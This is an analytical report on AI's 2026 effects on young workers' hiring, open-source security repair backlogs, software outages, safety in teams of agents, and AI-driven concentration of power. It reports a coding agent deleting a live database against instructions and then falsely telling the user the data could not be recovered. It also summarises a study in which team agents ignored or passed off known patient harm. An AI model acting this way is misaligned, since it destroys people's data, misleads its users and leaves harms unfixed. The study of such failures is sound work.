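US employers have hired fewer young people into jobs that AI can do. The clearest evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment by age.

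Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Overall employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The shortfall among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which workers resigned or were dismissed fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

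Employment trends also differed by how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. In occupations where people mostly worked with AI, employment was flat or rising, most clearly among experienced workers.

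Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in others. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects earned 13% less at first and were five percentage points less likely to be employed. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but ends up working in a shop earns less even if neither job pays less than it used to. *Graduating into Disruption* attributes part of the fall in earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors.

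### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The most common objection is that AI arrived at the same time as other changes. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that job postings for software developers peaked before ChatGPT existed. Early models could also do little programming. On a software engineering benchmark that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Some firms may have hired less in anticipation, but AI is a weak explanation for the first year of the decline.

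Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply to such objections in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They accept that interest rates affect total employment but doubt that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In a later payroll study, they test this and other explanations. The table shows how much worse young workers' employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each factor.

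| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity of the occupation to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates does not change the estimate. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is better evidence against higher rates as the explanation.

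Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. But if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for other reasons unrelated to AI, the adjusted estimate is more accurate.

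Over-hiring can't explain the whole pattern. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and young workers' employment in them has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also makes little difference to the decline.

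This last test shows that the decline extends beyond the software industry, but not what caused it among developers. Developers were the workers most affected by pandemic over-hiring, and in 2022 a change in American tax law stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. AI could be the main cause of the decline among young customer service staff but only one of several causes among young programmers.

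ADP's clients also differ from the economy as a whole. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was only about 2 points and could have been zero, while the ADP records showed 13 points over the same period. The two sources were much closer for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, and differed mainly for education, health and public administration. The decline in jobs like programming is therefore unlikely to be limited to ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that their results measure the causal effect of AI.

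### Developer employment and vacancies

The market for experienced developers has held up. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that the United States had more software developers as a share of its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000 a year. These figures do not cover 2026, when coding agents improved most.

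Vacancies rose during part of that later period. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15% rise in American listings for software developers, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen by 20%. DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), a machine-written news summary in Chinese that cites the job site Indeed, dates the rise from the launch of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. It says that listings for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period, and that senior roles made up 71% of the growth in developer listings between May 2025 and May 2026. It also cites an official American projection of 10% growth in developer employment between 2025 and 2035.

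This is roughly what elastic demand would look like, but the rise started from a low level after the fall that began in 2022, and it may have ended. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Product managers, who decide what to build, were doing better. That would make sense if agents had made programming faster, so that deciding what to program was now the slow step. Technology companies employ only some developers, though, and if banks and retailers built more of their own software, some jobs would move to them.

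Beginners have done worst on nearly every measure. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and the charity Girls Who Code showing that postings for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers rose sharply. The comparison starts in 2022, when hiring was close to its peak, so part of the fall is probably hiring returning to normal after the pandemic.

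*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a broader November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and the organisation RAISE US, found a similar pattern across office work. It reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study concluded that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", which matches the payroll data.

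The 1.5 million figure is the gap from a trend line, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Employment in core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), which was too early for AI to have started the decline. Output in these industries kept growing while employment fell by 1.9%. AI may have contributed to this later, but firms that hired too many people in 2021 could also have increased output with fewer workers.

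The study's figures on entry-level jobs are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. The difference is modest and may partly reflect other differences between industries.

### Where experienced reviewers would come from

Someone has to judge whether an agent's code is safe to release, and people usually learn to do this by spending years writing and fixing code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive.

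Suppose a junior developer costs a company $100,000 a year, including the time colleagues spend helping, and does routine work worth $90,000. The company is in effect paying $10,000 a year to train an experienced developer. If agents can do the same routine work for $5,000, the cost of training rises to $95,000 a year. The company recovers that money only if the developer stays, and a competitor that trained nobody can offer higher pay. Each company would therefore prefer to hire developers trained elsewhere.

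The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry hires 100 beginners a year, who need eight years to become good reviewers and then work for another 24. It always has 2,400 experienced reviewers. If it cuts hiring to 50 a year, the number of reviewers stays the same for eight years, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training, and then falls by 50 a year. Even if companies went back to hiring 100 as soon as the fall began, the number would keep falling for another eight years, to 2,000, while the new recruits trained. The amount of code to review might have grown many times over in the meantime.

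The strongest reason to doubt this prediction is that AI may learn to review code before the shortage arrives. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, and if that is roughly right, nobody will need human reviewers in 2034. The shortage would be worst if AI can replace beginners now but not experts for another 10 or 20 years, as people who stress weak links would expect.

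Companies could also train beginners by having them find faults that an instructor has planted in agents' code, much as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. AI tutors could shorten the eight years. Higher pay for senior developers also gives companies a reason to train their own, though competitors can offer that pay to recruit them once they are trained. It is unclear how well people can learn to judge code if they have rarely written any.

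Hiring data can't settle this yet, because the beginners who haven't been hired since 2023 would not have become senior until about 2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. That knowledge may stay valuable, but fewer people will have had the chance to acquire it.

### Early-career mathematicians

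Some young mathematicians are thinking of leaving academia before universities turn them away. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs by three MIT researchers, reports that about 70% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76% of those who answered a question about permanent academic jobs expected AI to make such jobs harder to get, while 7% expected it to make them easier to get. Because of AI, 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to.

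Many of them used AI anyway. Of those who said how, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors and 54% to prove particular results. More than half of those who rated the experience disliked it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, largely for fear of falling behind. Some had stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague used AI to solve the problem first. This could also harm training, since young researchers learn a good deal from discussing unsolved problems.

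The survey can't show how many mathematicians will leave. It began as a questionnaire among students in one department, who planned to write to it about AI, and spread to nearly 60 institutions, most of them American. Participation was voluntary, and people who were worried about AI had more reason to respond and to share the survey. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces the main question, which is also about a change in the probability of staying, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has almost decided to leave.

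The survey was done before Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, so a new survey might find more pessimism. A computer has checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines of code according to DeepTech, but mathematicians have not yet had time to understand it. Programs seldom come with a computer-checked proof that they are correct, so software depends even more on people who can find mistakes.

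## Reliability and security when software changes faster than people can check it

AI agents can write code and find flaws in it faster than people can review the changes and make repairs, so unfinished work piles up. If a project starts the week with B known flaws that nobody has fixed, it ends the week with:

B + flaws found − flaws fixed

Making software flaws easier to find makes software safer only if someone also fixes them. A team that can fix 20 flaws a week keeps up if 15 reports arrive each week. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year, and a new report then waits another year to be fixed.

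### The repair backlog in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed record of such a backlog. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reports what it finds to each project's maintainers. The table compares the company's figures for 22 May and 2 November. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which passed them on to other security specialists, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

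| | 22 May | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | +532 |
| Still open | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |

Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for each one that maintainers fixed in those 23 weeks. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the open reports, even if no more arrived.

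VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, gives a less favourable count. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes.

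Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to two ways of counting. The figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the figure of 217 includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". The broader count was 421 when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined it in September. By that count, maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in two months, rather than 15, but they had still fixed only one reported flaw in eight.

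Many more findings have not reached a maintainer. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step, and says it and its partners have not yet had time to report some of the flaws they have confirmed. Delay also wastes work, because other people find the same flaws in the meantime. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months.

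The size of the backlog overstates the danger. The reviewers judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but that figure includes already reported flaws and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix because they affect code that nobody can normally reach. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, often because maintainers asked for everything at once.

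Glasswing accounts for very little of the total increase in known flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue assigns a number to each publicly recorded flaw. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a slightly lower count from another tracker, 97,664 for 2026 against 48,150 for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI-assisted searching for most of the entries, but could trace only 442 to Anthropic. The rest come from many researchers and companies using their own tools. The count measures how many flaws are found, so it can double without software getting worse.

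Large companies can pay for faster repairs. Microsoft fixed 570 flaws in July, 400 in August and 974 in September, according to Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). In October it fixed more than 1,400, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. That was more than it had fixed in any full year before 2026.

Microsoft's customers then have to test and install the new versions, so part of the backlog moves to them. Their work grows more slowly than the number of flaws because each update delivers hundreds of fixes together. But any fix might break something. A hospital that tests each update against its patient records system has more to check when an update contains 1,400 fixes instead of 100, and it can't hire more testers every month.

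### Volunteer maintainers

Many open-source projects have no security department, only a few volunteers or part-time staff. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data that a great many other programs rely on. On 5 November his project received 45 vulnerability reports in one email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that it had signed up for in October. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided after several days of work:

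- Five reports described real vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Another 36 described ordinary bugs with no effect on security.
- Three described behaviour that was correct.
- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the very hole it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, and 11 of those problems were still open when Stenberg wrote. The email also listed 23 bugs that nobody had yet examined. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. The backwards report is a good reason not to let software apply such patches before a person has read them.

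Accurate vulnerability reports have turned out to be harder to cope with than false ones. curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 (Stenberg (2026), *curl security moves again*). By April, Stenberg was describing a "high volume high quality flood" of them (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*). Reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring. A maintainer can simply close a false report, but ignoring an accurate one leaves users exposed, and some of curl's maintainers also have paying customers who expect secure releases.

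Exaggerated severity ratings make it hard to decide what to fix first. In September, Garrity found that among findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In curl's November batch, the scanner rated 44 of the 45 flaws low, so the bigger problem there was the large number of ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities.

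Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws before a release fixes them, but sees no way to avoid this when all the key maintainers are overloaded. He is also reconsidering whether curl should stay in the scanning programme. Leaving would have a drawback, because an Anthropic researcher used the same scanner to find what Stenberg considers one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

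In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Split evenly among the 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports, the fund would give each about $51,000, roughly four months of an average American developer's pay. That would help a small project get through one batch of reports like curl's, but it would not pay for someone to handle reports every week for years.

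### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's estimate that the share has stayed at about 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws is this share multiplied by the total, so it doubles when the total doubles:

- In 2025, 1.4% of 48,150 flaws would be about 670.
- In 2026, 1.4% of 97,664 flaws would be about 1,370.

CyberScoop cites a lower VulnCheck share for flaws published in 2025, about 1%. At that rate the numbers would be roughly 480 and 980, which is still a doubling. This assumes the share stays the same, and recorded attacks have risen by less so far.

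| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | +103% |
| Flaws added to the US government's list of exploited ones | 224 | 324 by 27 November | +45% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, first half of the year | 194 | about 200 | +3% |

The second row comes from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and the third from VulnCheck. The increase could still come, because attackers often take months to use a flaw and investigators need time to notice the attacks. But many flaws found by AI may be of little use to attackers. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. If that rate is typical of flaws found by AI, the share of all flaws that are exploited will fall, and the number exploited will rise much more slowly than the total.

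Defenders have less time to patch software flaws than they used to. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of the fall may be a statistical effect, because a sharp rise in new flaws makes the average exploited flaw more recent. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. The two figures come from different data, so the gap of about ten days between them means little. But an organisation that takes three months to patch will often be too late, and about 23% of exploited flaws were already under attack by the time they were published.

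On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks new only in their speed, low cost and persistence, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

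This is encouraging for organisations that keep up with basic precautions. But one of those precautions is installing updates promptly, which a flood of fixes makes harder. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. Power stations and waterworks often run equipment for decades and can't easily stop it for an update.

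Some old systems have no maintainer. The company that made a factory's control unit may have closed, or the only programmer who knew a payroll system may have retired. When someone finds a flaw in such a system, attackers can exploit it, but the owner has nobody to ask for a fix. The owner can disconnect the system, put other protections around it or replace it, all of which cost money. AI agents might eventually make replacement much cheaper by rebuilding old programs, as they have rebuilt games, though somebody would still have to remove the flaws copied from the originals.

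The case that AI helps defenders is strongest where the people who find flaws can also fix them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic also reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. The Next Web reports that Oracle now issues security fixes monthly instead of quarterly.

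Anthropic expects software to end up "far safer than before" if the industry manages the transition (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Developers can search their code for flaws before they release it, whereas attackers usually have to wait until afterwards. Each repair also removes a flaw for good, so a program that rarely changes should eventually have few left.

Most programs do change, however. Suppose one has 1,000 hidden flaws. Its developers find and fix 10% of them each year, and new code adds 100, so the number stays constant. If AI raises the share they fix to 50%, the number falls towards 200. But if agents also write eight times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, new code adds 800 flaws a year and the number climbs towards 1,600. The long-run level is:

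new flaws per year / share of hidden flaws fixed per year

In this example, defenders benefit overall only if the number of new flaws grows less than fivefold. They can do better by checking new code before release, but that takes review time, which is already short. Companies like Microsoft or Mozilla can probably arrange these checks, but the maintainers of a neglected open-source library probably can't, even though the same large companies may build their products on it.

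### Outages without an attacker

Unchecked changes can also cause damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the file relied on 21 input values, but the program that read it supplied only 20. Earlier files had never used the last value, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed for months. An automatic checker passed the file because the checker also assumed 21 values. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The company had not released this kind of file to a few customers first, but it introduced staged releases afterwards.

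Releasing software in stages does not catch every fault. According to Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, engineers had installed a new feature two weeks earlier, one region at a time. Nothing went wrong then because the faulty code did not run until someone entered a particular kind of policy setting. When a setting with blank fields arrived, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. The code had no handling for such an error and no switch to turn the feature on gradually. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but one large region took nearly three hours to recover.

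Neither company blamed AI-written code, but the incidents still matter for AI agents because both faults passed the kind of automated safeguards that companies depend on when nobody reads each change. In a well-known case from July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin wrote that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that this was impossible.

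When many companies use the same software, one fault can disrupt them all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, about ten companies fail each month, and their customers can switch to one of the others. If the faults all come from one shared component, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 companies fail together, leaving customers with no alternative. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases. Companies that share no code could face a similar risk if they all use the same few AI models and those models tend to make the same mistakes.

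Outages also last longer when nobody understands the failed program. Google's engineers knew their system well enough to find the fault quickly. A team that has approved thousands of changes from agents without reading them must first work out how the program is supposed to behave. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, 1% of them cause an outage, and each outage takes an hour to repair. The team has one hour of outages a week. With agents it makes 500 changes, each half as likely to fail, but each repair takes three hours, so the weekly total rises to 7.5 hours. Agents can also help diagnose faults, and if they cut each repair to 20 minutes, the total falls to 50 minutes.

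### Responsibility in teams of agents

Companies increasingly split a large job among several agents, which can leave no agent responsible for problems between the parts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents act as safely as a single agent with the same underlying model. In the main experiment, either a single agent or a team built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that could not message each other.

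The instructions set two conflicting goals. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 a patient. Within the budget, a program could treat only 14 patients and catch at most half of the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving lives, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

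With all five Claude models in the study, teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than 5 for the two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on a different task.

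Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to act less when others who could act are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here that meant no agent repaired the whole program.

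The researchers used a regression to see how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The gap was 18 points among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the whole program. It was 17 points when the runs also matched on whether an agent had noticed the harm, and 4 points when they also matched on whether one had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Most of that comes from whether an agent tried to fix the harm, so failing to act on a known problem seems to have mattered more than failing to find it.

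They also tried several changes to the way the teams worked:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught compared with the plain team, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and trying to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

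The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, which stated the program's safety requirements, before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious. Using both measures together was the most reliable approach, and in the recommender task it brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent's result.

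Reviews did not reliably help, whether the reviewer was a separate agent, another programmer or the manager, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The gain from a group chat was not statistically significant. These results are discouraging for companies that hope to replace scarce human reviewers with more agents that check each other's work. Giving one named agent the authority to fix anything helped more than any form of review.

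The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis task. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts. The researchers tested a similar remedy on consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's.

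## Concentration of power in companies and governments

Faster AI research could put one company or country so far ahead that nobody else could compete with or restrain it. AI agents could also do the work of the employees, soldiers and officials whose cooperation leaders now need. Either change would give fewer people a say in important decisions.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same steady pace, and company A is six months ahead of company B. A's models then reach a level at which they make A's research five times as fast. B gets the same speed-up six months later, when its own models reach that level. The table shows each company's progress from that level, in months of work at the old pace.

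| Months since A sped up | Company A | Company B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | −3 | 18 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 12 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The gap grows from 6 to 30 months of progress at the old pace, then stays there because both companies are moving at the new pace. B is still six months behind by the calendar, but each company now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in two and a half years. OpenAI took about that long to get from GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to the first version of ChatGPT.

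If research becomes k times as fast, a lead of T months grows to k × T months of progress at the old pace. METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast, which would turn a six-month lead into one of about ten months. The gap would grow further if the leader, A, kept accelerating, and it would close if A's progress stalled. Suppose A moved at about five times the old pace and hit a limit after 24 months' worth of old-pace progress. A would reach the limit in about five months, and B would catch up six months later.

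The example also assumes that B gets no help from AI until its own models are good enough. If A sold B access to its best model after two months, and B's research went five times as fast from then on, the gap would stop growing once it reached 14 months.

### What narrows a lead

Company B can copy some of A's advances by asking A's model many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. A can make this harder by hiding its model's step-by-step reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but it has to show customers some output to sell a useful product. Distillation doesn't work on a model that A keeps to itself.

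Theft can help B even then. If B got a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, it would catch up at once, provided it had enough chips to run the copy. A stolen description of a training method would save B less time, because B would still have to use it to train a model. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

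Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Job changes could spread less knowledge as AI takes over research, because fewer people would know how the best methods work.

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. They scored 8 points lower on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A university or a small company can use an open-weight model without the leading developer's permission, and the developer that released it can't take it back. But if developers of closed models began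 to progress five times as fast before open-weight developers did, a four-month lag would grow to 20 months of progress at the old pace.

The supply of chips limits all AI developers. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so their compute can still grow faster than the total supply if they take a larger share of it. Once they can't increase their share any further, they could keep up their recent growth only if the world built chips and data centres faster, and spending on these is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A shortage makes it harder for a leading company to extend its lead by buying chips, although the company with the best models may also be able to pay the most for them.

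### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from some of these five companies, so the developers of some of the best models depend on their competitors.

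Customers have moved between developers quickly, and being first did not protect OpenAI's market share. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. A few companies had most of the market throughout this period.

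The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese buyers' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, about a fourteenth of the five American companies' share. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

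Even so, Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch AI's index by only seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. They do even better on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 there and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Stanford University's annual review of AI (reported in The Next Web, 2026). That 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, so the gap in difficult research could be larger.

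The American advantage in compute has therefore produced only a modest lead so far, but automated research could make compute matter more. While people do the research, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival may have no more researchers. Once AI does the research, that company can run ten times as many automated researchers and ten times as many experiments. If λ, which allows for duplicated work, is 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's middle value, the company would progress about four times as fast as its rival.

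### Models that outsiders can't test

Comparisons of this kind cover only models that the public can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought it safe to release them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

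The sources are anonymous, but some of what these models can do is public. For example, an unreleased version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Before a release, a company has to build misuse filters, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model in skills such as designing slides, none of which helps it build the next model. Releasing models that threaten jobs could also provoke the public and the government. A company that thought it was close to superintelligence would care less about selling access to its current model.

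Even a constant delay between internal use and public release would matter more as progress sped up. If a company releases each model three months after it starts using it, the public is three months of progress behind. If progress became five times faster, the same delay would leave the public behind by what used to be 15 months of progress. Comparisons of released models also understate the company's lead. If a Chinese rival releases its models immediately and appears to be seven months behind, it is actually ten months behind.

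Patel proposes that companies give the public access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Patel argues that a company that can't trust a model with customers should trust it even less to design the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

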